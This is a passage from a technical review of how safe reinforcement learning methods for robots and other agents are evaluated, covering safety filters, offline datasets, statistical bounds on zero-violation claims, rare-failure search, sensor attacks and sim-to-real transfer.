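| Point, 1 hazard | 0.5078 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.2619 | 0.0135 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.5208 | 0.0152 | 0.0000 | 0.1710 |
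| Point, 1 pillar | 0.2414 | 0.0020 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.4112 | 0.0427 | 0.0000 | 0.0114 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.1552 | 0.0709 | 0.0000 | 0.0147 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.3840 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0313 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.3559 | 0.3516 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.2395 | 0.2060 | 0.2665 | 0.3437 |

With TRPO, the filter brought cost to zero on only two of the nine tasks. It greatly reduced cost for the Point robot, but more cost remained when there were more obstacles. The assumption that only one obstacle is critical at a time could explain this, although the paper does not test that explanation. The filter made little difference for the four-legged Ant or the two-legged Walker. This may be because the guarantee requires a robot that can accelerate in any direction on demand, which a legged robot cannot do.

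S-3PO did better, with zero cost at the end of training on seven tasks. On Ant, the result seems to be due to the policy, since the filter alone achieved so little there. On Walker, S-3PO had a higher cost than plain TRPO even with the filter on.

These figures describe only the end of training, while the abstract claims zero violations throughout. The paper also reports the average cost per step over all of training. For Point with eight pillars, it is 0.0002, or roughly 1,200 steps of contact per run of 6 million steps. The average is also 0.0002 for Ant, and it is 0.0025 for Walker. Even an average that rounds to 0.0000 could include almost 300 steps of contact with a pillar. The same averages appear under both the training and evaluation headings, so one set is probably a copy, but the paper defines them as averages over training. By that definition, S-3PO did not achieve zero training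 violations on at least three of the nine tasks.

Without the filter, S-3PO's cost was zero on four tasks. On the task with eight hazards it was 0.1710, about twice the 0.0865 of the policy TRPO learned with ISSA, so training on imaginary cost does not always produce a safer policy. On the task with eight pillars, S-3PO's cost was much lower than that of the policy TRPO learned with ISSA (0.0147 versus 0.6910), but S-3PO earned about 22% less reward than plain TRPO.

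After each round of training, Sun and colleagues tested the policy without the filter for only 10,000 steps, or ten full episodes. With two seeds, a single step of contact with a pillar should raise the average by 0.05. The printed values of 0.0114 and 0.0147 are smaller, so the table must involve more averaging than the paper describes.

How often the filter acts shows how much the policy still depends on it. With one hazard, TRPO triggered the filter 0.27 times per step and S-3PO 0.03 times, or about 28 times in a full episode. S-3PO's policy still had zero cost on this task when it ran without the filter. This is possible because the index responds before the robot reaches the hazard, so some blocked actions would not have caused a violation. The proof does not explain this result, however, because it requires that the filter never act. On Walker, S-3PO triggered the filter as often as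 TRPO did.

### A safe policy and a safe pair

Training with a safety filter tests the policy and the filter together. The combination can have zero violations even if the policy alone would violate a constraint in every episode. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, for example, reports zero violations for a policy combined with a filter. If the filter is formally verified, it may be possible to prove that the combination is safe, but the proof doesn't cover the policy alone.

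Whether this matters depends on what the developer intends to deploy. If the filter stays in place, the pair is the right thing to test, and the robot needs a working predictor and enough computing power to use it at every step. Sun and colleagues assume that such a predictor needs too much computation to run after training. On that assumption, the last column of the table is relevant to deployment and the one to its left to training.

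A filter can also be added only after training. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) includes this arrangement in a study of tutoring software, where the agent chooses what to teach next and earns reward for keeping students engaged. In the simplest test, the agent chooses between an action that earns a reward of 1 but violates a constraint because the student learns nothing, and one that earns 0.6 and teaches the student something.

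An ordinary learner soon chose the first action almost every time, and it violated the constraint in 99.8% of the last 1,000 of its 20,000 training episodes. A filter added only for evaluation blocked that action, which eliminated violations during evaluation but not during training. Reward fell from 0.999 to 0.0005 because the policy had almost stopped choosing the second action.

The loss of reward depends on how the filter works. A filter that substituted the second action for the first would have kept the full 0.6. But no filter added after training can undo the violations that occurred during it. The paper's labels make the two phases easy to confuse. One table lists a zero violation rate for the filtered method's training, although, according to the text, the filter operates only during evaluation.

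### Ruling out actions from the start

Olukola and Rahimi's MC-CPO applies part of its protection from the first training step. The designers supply a graph of which concepts a student must master before others. The agent may present a concept only if its estimate of the student's mastery of every prerequisite reaches a threshold. The policy gives all other concepts a probability of exactly zero, whatever the weights of its neural network, so it cannot break this rule even before it has learned anything.

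This is a much stronger claim than that of EVO, the 2025 method that used "zero constraint violations" to mean an average cost below 25. But it applies only to a rule that someone can write down and check before each action. Whether a student has met the prerequisites can be checked from the current state, while a robot has to predict the effects of its motors to tell whether an action is permitted.

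The rule also depends on the estimate of mastery. If the estimate is too high, the software can present a concept too early and record no violation. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge this problem. When they added noise to the estimates in a simulation, reward hardly changed and the agent still met its other constraints. However, that test did not measure how many concepts a student received too early.

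The zero-violation result covers only one of the paper's four constraints. The other three limit slow progress, undemanding work and engagement without learning. MC-CPO handles them with budgets and multipliers, much like a Lagrangian method, so it can exceed the budgets during training. In the two-action test, violations became rare only after an initial period. In a simulation with 25 concepts, eight of ten seeds ended within all three budgets, with a tolerance of 10%. In environments built from the records of two real tutoring platforms, two of ten seeds did so for one platform and none for the other.

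### Learning from recorded data

An offline learner takes no unsafe steps during training because it does not act in the environment. It learns a policy from a fixed record of the states, actions, rewards and costs in earlier episodes. Any violations in that record were committed by the person or policy that collected the data.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides a collection of such records, called DSRL, with more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks in three simulators, including Safety Gymnasium. The researchers trained ordinary safe learners, such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, while raising or lowering the cost limit. They kept the learners' actions fairly random to get more varied behaviour, then removed episodes that were too similar to others. The collection deliberately spans a wide range of costs, so it includes many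 unsafe steps that agents took while learning.

These violations did no harm because they happened in simulation. In a real application, the record might come from human drivers or an existing controller, and it would include their accidents and near misses. Offline learning can still be the safer choice, since it learns from violations that have already happened instead of causing new ones.

The unsafe episodes affect what the agent learns. Liu and colleagues trained one policy to imitate every episode and another to imitate only episodes within the cost limit. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, the first had an average cost of 3.03 times the limit, and the second 0.75 times. The second also earned less reward, 0.34 compared with 0.46 on the benchmark's scale. More advanced methods try to learn from the high-cost episodes without copying them. Their results varied, which Liu and colleagues attribute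 largely to the difficulty of estimating future cost from data alone. A learner that underestimates an action's cost cannot correct the estimate by trying the action.

A policy counts as safe in this benchmark if its average cost is within the limit, which is 20, 40 or 80 for Safety Gymnasium. On the harder of two tasks in which a car drives in a circle, all seven methods had average costs at least 2.53 times the limit. A few entries have a cost of 0.0. One method achieved this on a running task with a simulated car, with a reward of 0.87, where 1 is about the best on record. Two methods also had a cost of 0.0 on a task with a four-legged robot, but their reward was −1.01.

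Offline learning also depends on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as if they had low cost and high reward. Some methods then performed drastically worse, with higher cost and lower reward. An unreported accident could have a similar effect, because the training data would include only the driver's quick arrival.

An offline policy first acts in the environment during evaluation, so any mistakes first appear then. If developers test 20 candidate policies on a real robot and keep the best, a count of training-time violations leaves out any that the other 19 caused.

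## How much a test without violations can show

A policy that takes no unsafe step during a test may be safe, or it may fail so rarely that no failure occurred in the test. The number of test episodes determines how high the policy's failure rate could plausibly be, provided that the episodes are independent and nobody picked the policy because of its result. Here, a failure is an episode with at least one unsafe step, so the failure probability p is P(C > 0), or one minus the safety probability.

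### The bound for zero failures

If every episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n episodes are free of failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean test happen less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n independent trials produces no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability per trial, p, is the value that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

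| Episodes, none of them a failure | Upper bound on p | Chance that a policy failing once in 1,000 episodes gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

The SB-TRPO comparison averages its results over 50 episodes. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, a test of that size has only about a 5% chance of detecting a failure. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes, a tester needs about 3 million episodes without a violation. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 150 times as many steps as Wagner and colleagues used to train each seed.

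The same problem arises in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to keep the 3/n rule in mind whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero.

The 95% refers to the testing procedure. A policy with a failure probability above the bound would pass less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that this particular policy has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test. Replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.10 or 0.01 gives a bound of about 2.3/n at 90% confidence or 4.6/n at 99%.

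The error bars that reinforcement learning papers usually print are useless when a test records no violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common kinds. One adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which is zero if every result is zero. The other, the bootstrap, resamples the observed results many times, but resampling zeros only produces more zeros. Both would give an interval of 0 to 0, no matter how many episodes were tested.

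*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound instead. This bound comes from the exact binomial distribution, and with zero failures it is the formula above. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) criticises Clopper–Pearson bounds as loose, meaning that they can require more episodes than necessary, but the one-sided bound is not loose when there are zero failures. A policy whose true failure rate is just below the bound still passes more than 5% of the time, so a smaller bound would be wrong too often.

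Even a few failures greatly increase the number of episodes a test needs. GS and colleagues calculate that showing at 90% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 306 if ten do. At 95% confidence, a test with no failures needs 59 episodes.

### What the bound is about

An upper bound on the probability of failure depends on how failure is defined. In one of the CORE-RL tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. The policy, trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, had no safety failures in 10,000 episodes, and GS and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.0004. But they count a safety failure only when an episode's cost exceeds 100. The policy's average cost was about 30, which means it broke the speed limit about 30 times per episode and exceeded the cost limit of 25 used in its training.

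They also tried other thresholds, this time counting an episode as a failure if the robot exceeded the cost threshold or did not complete the task. They averaged the upper bound over nine levels of deliberately harmful disturbance, from none to moderate. The average was 0.03 with a threshold of 100 and 0.80 with a threshold of 25.

### Steps, episodes and training runs

The steps of an episode are not independent, because they share a layout and each begins where the last one ended. A robot inside a hazard at one step will probably still be there at the next, and a robot that starts in an easy layout may be safe for the whole episode. Fifty episodes of 1,000 steps therefore don't provide 50,000 independent trials, so it is wrong to apply the 3/n rule with n = 50,000 and conclude that the share of unsafe steps is below 0.006%.

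The invented Policy B is unsafe throughout 2% of its episodes and safe in all the others. Its true share of unsafe steps is 2%, more than 300 times the supposed bound, yet it passes a 50-episode test 36% of the time. Since a failing episode may be unsafe from start to finish, 50 episodes without violations only show that the share of unsafe steps is at most 5.8%.

Episodes are independent only if the tester makes them so. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new random disturbances for each episode, and they reset the simulator so that nothing carries over. If a tester runs 50 episodes on ten fixed layouts, and both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, 40 of the episodes exactly repeat earlier ones and the test has only ten trials. Episodes from the end of a training log come from several successive policies, so a log without violations puts an upper bound only on the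 average failure probability of those policies.

The bound also applies only to the policy tested, under the test conditions. GS and colleagues trained one policy per method and environment, with a single seed. Their 10,000 episodes provide a lot of evidence about that policy but very little about others the same method would produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed an anecdote, and lists random initialisation, exploration, the order of stored experience and the behaviour of graphics processors among the reasons training runs differ.

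For a claim about the method, each training run is one trial, which succeeds if the finished policy passes the test. If all five runs pass, the formula shows that up to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, of further training runs could yield a policy that would fail the same test. Testing each policy on more episodes makes the test harder to pass but doesn't lower this figure.

The SSAC results in Safety Gym illustrate the difference. Each plotted point covers about 100 episodes from five seeds. If none of those episodes had an unsafe step, the upper bound on the five policies' average failure probability would be 3.0%. For any one policy, tested for only about 20 episodes, the bound would be 14%. For SSAC as a training method, tested with only five seeds, it would be 45%.

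*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up training problems for robots, does treat whole runs as its trials. With ten runs per task, an outcome that never occurs could still have a probability of up to 28% by the paper's formula, the Wilson interval, or 26% by the one above. To lower that bound to 5%, an experimenter would need 59 training runs, all successful.

Most published advice on seeds is about comparing algorithms' average scores. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how many runs such a comparison needs. *Position* (2024) finds that bootstrap intervals are trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. Safe reinforcement learning papers typically use five seeds.

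### Picking a policy because it passed

Suppose a team has 50 policies that each fail in 2% of episodes, and tests each for 50 episodes. Each policy has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of passing with no failures, so about 18 are expected to pass. If the team publishes one of these and reports 0 failures in 50 episodes, the report is accurate but contains almost no information, because a team with 50 such policies is practically certain to find one that passes.

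The 50 policies could be checkpoints (copies saved at different points in one training run), or they could come from different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) or different candidate cost functions, as in the AutoCost search. Selecting which tasks to emphasise can have the same effect. A method whose policies fail in 2% of episodes on each of seven tasks will pass a 50-episode test on two or three of them, and a paper that emphasises those tasks will make the method look safer than it is.

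In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested 50 saved versions of an agent trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After a random test totaling 500,000 episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so the test gave no reason to prefer one of these to another. The researchers then tested every version for 160,000 episodes, and all but two fell at least once. At least 34 of the 36 clean records were therefore due to too little testing. Even the remaining two could fail as often as once in 53,000 episodes. Choosing the last version would not have helped, because reliability went up and down during training.

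The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again in new episodes. In the invented example, the winner would have only a 36% chance of passing a second 50-episode test. If running new episodes is impractical, the tester can widen the bound. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates, which leaves 0.1% for each of 50. The bound is then 1 − 0.001^(1/50), or 13% instead of 5.8%. GS and colleagues correct their bounds this way for the nine noise settings in which they test each policy.

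Deciding when to stop testing is another form of selection. GS and colleagues suggest that testers can save effort by starting small and adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. But their thresholds of 45, 77 and 105 episodes are valid only if the tester fixed the number beforehand. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes has a 10% chance of passing at 45. If the tester checks at 45, 77 and 105 episodes and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 18%. Checking interim results requires bounds designed for repeated checks.

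### Searching for rare failures

Random testing spends most of its episodes in situations that the policy handles easily. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reviews ways to concentrate on the difficult ones. Falsification methods only try to find a failure. Others look for the most likely failure or estimate how often failures occur.

Uesato and colleagues did both falsification and estimation. They wanted a network that predicts, from an episode's starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. But a good agent fails so rarely that there are almost no failures to learn from. Their best humanoid agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, and gave it the agent's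 stage of training as an extra input.

To find a failure, the search draws 10,000 random starting poses for the humanoid, runs the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. In the second experiment, a simulated car has to avoid hitting the walls of a randomly generated track, and the search draws 1,000 tracks at a time. For finding a failure, the table gives the median over five agents. For estimating the failure probability, it gives the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

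| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Estimate p, driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Estimate p, humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

In the median case on the humanoid task, the random search took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A search that used less compute reran the starting poses that had caused falls in training, and needed about 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but not all others.

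### Importance sampling

A tester who deliberately chooses hard cases will see too many failures, so the raw failure rate has to be corrected. Importance sampling does this by giving each episode a weight:

estimate of p = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_nf_n)/n, with w_i = P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

Here f_i is 1 if episode i failed and 0 otherwise, x_i is its starting situation, P(x_i) is the probability of that situation in the ordinary environment, and Q(x_i) is its probability in the test.

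Suppose that one layout in 1,000 has a narrow gap between hazards, and that the robot fails in half of these layouts and in no others. The true failure probability is 0.0005, so random testing would take 2,000 episodes on average to produce one failure. If the tester makes half the layouts narrow, each narrow layout gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 100 episodes, about 25 fail, and the estimate is 25 × 0.002/100, or 0.0005 again.

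The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but how much it varies depends on Q. If the predictor misses a dangerous situation, making it rare in the test, most tests will not include it and will underestimate p, while an occasional test will include it with a very large weight and overestimate p. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their method also assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions fail, and they do not claim a guarantee.

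Their predictor controls only the start of an episode. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the sampling depend on the system's state throughout an episode. On four systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from random testing and earlier importance sampling. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) deals with failures that depend on many variables and includes a test on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) recommends importance sampling for measuring risk in simulation, because unsafe states may appear too rarely in ordinary runs to give a reliable estimate.

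A recent study with physical robots shows that importance sampling can reduce the number of test runs needed but still leaves uncertainty. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict failures and used it to choose training and test situations. (This is a different He from the AutoCost researcher.) Their original policy for a four-legged robot failed in about 0.036% of simulated runs, so random testing would need about 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures. Using about 120,000 importance-sampled runs for each system, they estimated that retraining had cut the failure rate to 0.015%.

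Another test used a robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The 50 trials were weighted so unequally that, by a standard measure, they were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted trials. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2–16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3–6.6%). These intervals don't include uncertainty about the predictor. The same predictor was used to select the training situations, decide which of two policies should act, and select the test situations, so a type of failure that it doesn't detect could be missed at all three steps.

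### When the search finds nothing

One unsafe episode disproves a claim that none can occur, but a search that finds no failures shows only that the episodes it ran were safe. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification methods usually cover a limited part of the space of failures. Nobody can turn "the optimiser found no failure after 10,000 attempts" into a failure probability without knowing how the optimiser chose those attempts.

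If the tester sampled independently from a known distribution Q, a bound is possible. After n clean episodes, the probability of failure under Q is at most about 3/n. A situation is at most w_max times as likely in the ordinary environment as in the test, where w_max is the largest possible weight, so

p ≤ 3·w_max/n

The weights average 1, so w_max is at least 1 and this bound is never better than the 3/n from random testing. It can be much worse. If only 1% of episodes come from the ordinary distribution and the rest from situations predicted to be risky, w_max can be as high as 100, and 10,000 episodes without violations then show only that p is at most 3%. With an even split, w_max is at most 2 and the bound is at most 6/n. Uesato and colleagues propose a similar safeguard: running random and guided tests side by side, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

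A search that finds no violations can still be good evidence if there is reason to trust the predictor, for instance because the same search quickly finds failures in slightly weaker versions of the policy. The formula does not include this judgement about the search. The 2026 paper on viable initial sets proposes an importance-sampling estimator with finite-sample guarantees, which would let testers attach an explicit confidence level to such results.

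### What a report has to include

To calculate a bound from a claim of zero violations, a reader needs the following information:

- The definition of a failure, including the cost function, any threshold above zero, the length of an episode and whether a safety filter was active.
- The number of test episodes for each finished policy, with learning switched off, and the number that contained an unsafe step. An average cost of 0.00 is no substitute for these counts.
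- How the experimenters drew starting states and layouts, and whether any of them repeated.
- Whether the policy drew its actions at random. Uesato and colleagues roughly halved their driving agent's failure probability by always taking the most likely action.
- The number of training runs, with separate results for each, including runs that the experimenters discarded.
- The number of checkpoints, settings and tasks that they tried, and whether the reported episodes helped them choose.
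- Whether they fixed the number of episodes in advance and, if not, what made them stop.
- For a guided search, the sampling distribution and the weights.

Suppose a paper reports ten training runs, with none discarded, and tests each final policy on 1,000 new episodes. No unsafe step occurs in any of the 10,000 episodes. At 95% confidence, the average failure probability of the ten policies is at most 0.03% per episode. For a single policy chosen before the test, the upper bound is 0.3%. At the same confidence level, up to 26% of further training runs could still produce a policy that would fail the same 1,000-episode test.

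## What happens when conditions differ from the test

Ten thousand independent episodes without an unsafe step put a policy's failure probability below 0.03% at 95% confidence, but only for episodes from the distribution that the testers sampled. Suppose that, after deployment, a share q of episodes involves a condition that never occurred in the test, such as a wet floor, and that the policy fails in a fraction r of those. Its overall failure probability is then

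(1 − q)·p + q·r

where p is the failure probability under test conditions. With p = 0.03%, q = 1% and r = 50%, the result is about 0.53%, nearly 18 times the bound. More episodes of the same test would lower the bound on p but provide no information about r.

### Sensor readings

A policy acts on its sensor readings, which may differ from the true state. If a speed sensor reads slightly low, a robot that has learned to run just below a speed limit will run above it. An early study of this problem in safe reinforcement learning, *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), measured how much harm small errors can do when an attacker chooses them. The attacker can change each number in the observation by at most ε, but cannot alter the robot or its surroundings.

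The attack uses a critic Q_c(s, a), a network that predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s. At each step, the attacker looks for the false observation s̃ that solves

maximise E[Q_c(s, ã)], with ã drawn from π(·|s̃)

The attacker wants the false reading to make the policy choose an action that is dangerous in the true state s. Because the policy and the critic are both neural networks, the attacker can calculate how a small change in the reading would alter the predicted cost, then adjust the reading to increase that cost.

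A second attack maximises predicted reward instead. If it pushes the robot's reward above the most that any policy can earn within the cost limit, the robot must be violating that limit, even though it appears to be doing well.

Liu and colleagues trained policies with a version of PPO-Lagrangian and then attacked them. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Car Circle again rewards driving around a circle wider than the safe area. The table gives the average cost per episode, over five seeds with 50 episodes each. The last two columns cover policies trained under the maximum-cost attack, a defence known as adversarial training.

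| Task and ε | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack | Defended, maximum-cost | Defended, maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Run, 0.05 | 0.16 | 184.04 | 184.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Drone Run, 0.025 | 0.00 | 79.00 | 78.82 | 3.00 | 13.48 |
| Ant Run, 0.025 | 1.30 | 65.56 | 120.68 | 2.21 | 5.30 |
| Car Circle, 0.05 | 1.32 | 38.56 | 89.23 | 1.44 | 8.99 |

The undefended drone policies had an average cost of 0.0 without an attack and 79 with one. On Car Run, the attacks also raised reward from 561 to 625, so a supervisor monitoring only reward would have seen an improvement.

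Adversarial training helped greatly, but it reduced reward without an attack from 561 to 506 on Car Run and from 447 to 270 on Car Circle. Liu and colleagues tested these policies with the same ε as in training, so the results don't show what a larger error would do. Training with random sensor noise was less effective, leaving a cost of 184 on Car Run under the maximum-cost attack.

These attacks select the worst available error at every step, a pattern that ordinary sensor noise would almost never produce. They show that dangerous errors exist within a small range, but not how often a real sensor would produce them. The paper proves a limit on the possible damage, but only for policies that barely react to changes in their readings. At γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, an error that shifts the policy's action probabilities by 0.1 percentage points could still add about 28 to the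 discounted cost.

A count of violations can also understate the harm. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that an attack may end an episode early, for instance by making the robot fall, which can lower the episode's total cost. If a robot takes 20 unsafe steps in 1,000, and an attack makes it take 10 unsafe steps in 50 before it falls, the total cost halves while the rate of unsafe steps rises from 2% to 20%.

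### Start states and layouts

Safety Gym's standard test draws its layouts from the training distribution, so a policy can pass even if it has learned to avoid hazards only in common arrangements. When a gap is narrower than usual, or a goal is right beside a hazard, the policy's network has to respond to inputs unlike any it saw in training.

Testing on goals held out from training may not reveal this weakness. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can often reach a held-out goal by interpolating between nearby training goals. The paper instead places goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the area during training and near the edge during evaluation.

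*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same design to test agents that adapt to a new task from a record of recent experience, without changing the network's weights. It reports that agents trained with a wide range of cost targets could adjust to a given cost budget in the shifted layouts. This is successful transfer, but an agent can stay within a budget and still take some unsafe steps. The paper also tests running robots at target speeds that were absent from training but drawn from the same range. It classes these as new cases from a familiar distribution, which are easier than the shifted layouts.

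### Mass, friction and delay

A policy can also fail because the same action has a different effect. A robot moving at speed v that can slow down at a rate a, and whose brakes respond after a delay τ, needs a stopping distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

At 1 metre per second, with a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and no delay, the stopping distance is 0.25 metres. A slippery floor that halves the deceleration doubles the stopping distance to 0.5 metres, and a delay of 0.1 seconds adds another 0.1 metres. A policy that has learned to brake 0.3 metres from a hazard would record no violations on the original floor but would enter the hazard on the slippery one. Training for reward encourages such narrow margins, because braking early wastes time.

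Robust methods train the policy against the worst dynamics within a chosen range. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) tests this on a cart that must balance a pole, with noise added to the state after each action. An ordinary constrained learner had an average cost of 294.6. The paper's robust version reduced this to 177.8, while reward fell only from 495.2 to 494.8. A rival robust method had a cost of 213.5, slightly above the limit.

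*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also uses a cart and pole and tests its policies at increasing levels of distortion. One of its robust methods had the lowest cost at every level. However, the cost is the cart's speed minus 0.15, so slow periods can cancel out fast ones.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting the highest cost instead of the total. All the methods it compares were safe during training on a simulated running robot. When the researchers disturbed the dynamics in a later test, their robustly trained policy kept its peak cost below the threshold and earned the most reward. They trained it with a disturbance of 2.0 and tested it at 1.5, so the test did not include a disturbance stronger than the one used in training.

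### From simulation to a real robot

A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways, and nobody can list them all in advance. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many simulators with different physical properties, such as mass and friction. The cost constraint then applies to the average over simulators. If a policy has a cost of 10 in nine simulators and 100 in the tenth, its average is 19, which is within a limit of 25. A real robot that resembles the tenth would have a cost of 100.

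SPiDR, a method from As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, adds a penalty wherever the simulators disagree:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a)

Here c is the ordinary cost and λ is a positive weight. To calculate v, the algorithm has several simulators predict the state that follows action a in state s and adds up the variances of the predicted values. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations, such as fast turns, in which small physical differences have large effects.

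The researchers trained SPiDR's policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the limit on both robots, in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. Domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. On the Go1, SPiDR completed all of its trials without falling, while RAMU, another robust method, completed only about 12% and fell in the others.

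In six further tests, the researchers trained in one simulator and evaluated in another. For five of them, they changed a property, such as mass or motor strength, that had stayed fixed during training. In the sixth, they trained a race car with a simplified model and tested it with realistic tyre forces and motor behaviour. Over five seeds, SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, while domain randomisation met it on none. Domain randomisation still violated the constraint on the race car when the researchers widened the range of simulators, even when they extended the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

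This is good evidence that the method can keep average cost within a limit on real hardware, but it does not show that unsafe steps never occur. Even if all ten Go1 trials had been free of violations, the failure probability could still be as high as 26%. The proof also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the difference between simulation and reality, and nobody can measure that effect without data from the real robot. Disagreement between simulators is only a proxy for it. If all the simulators omit the same effect, they may all produce the same wrong prediction, although SPiDR did cope with the missing tyre forces.

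As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. With this approach, the first deployment is safe only if the starting value is large enough.

A robot can also continue learning after the transfer. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), starts from a policy trained under the wrong dynamics and improves it under the true ones. Over five seeds on real hardware, it satisfied the constraint throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the starting policy.

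### Testing a policy before it acts

A developer who already has a safe policy in operation can use its data to check a replacement. This is the idea behind Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, present as a test for policies trained in simulation. Dejavu uses importance sampling to give more weight to episodes in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. The weight of the cost at step t is

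ρ_t = [π_new(a₀|s₀)/π_old(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π_new(a_t|s_t)/π_old(a_t|s_t)]

Dejavu uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost in the real environment, and the developer deploys the policy only if the bound is within the limit. The test remains valid even if the simulator is bad, because all the data come from the real environment. But a bad simulator may produce candidate policies that need much more data to pass or that never pass.

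The weights can become enormous. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each action, the weight is 6.2 after ten steps and about 83 million after 100. The new policy therefore has to stay close to the old one. Dejavu also caps the weights, and if the cap takes effect, the estimated cost may be too low.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 seeds, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Dejavu stayed within its permitted error rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR, whose penalty the researchers had to tune for each task. CPO, which learned directly in the second simulator, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. On the two robot tasks, Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of data from the second simulator, which would take a real robot about 56 hours to collect at 50 steps per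 second.

### Other agents

In traffic, other drivers are part of the environment. A policy trained among cautious drivers may learn to pull out in front of them. It will then cause collisions when it meets drivers who don't brake, even if its sensors and brakes work as they did in the test.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a safety layer to driving policies and tests it mainly on a merging road. In further tests on a highway, an intersection and a racetrack, the layer lowered the collision rate by amounts that depended on the road. The researchers describe these further tests as a stress test, not as evidence that the layer will work everywhere.

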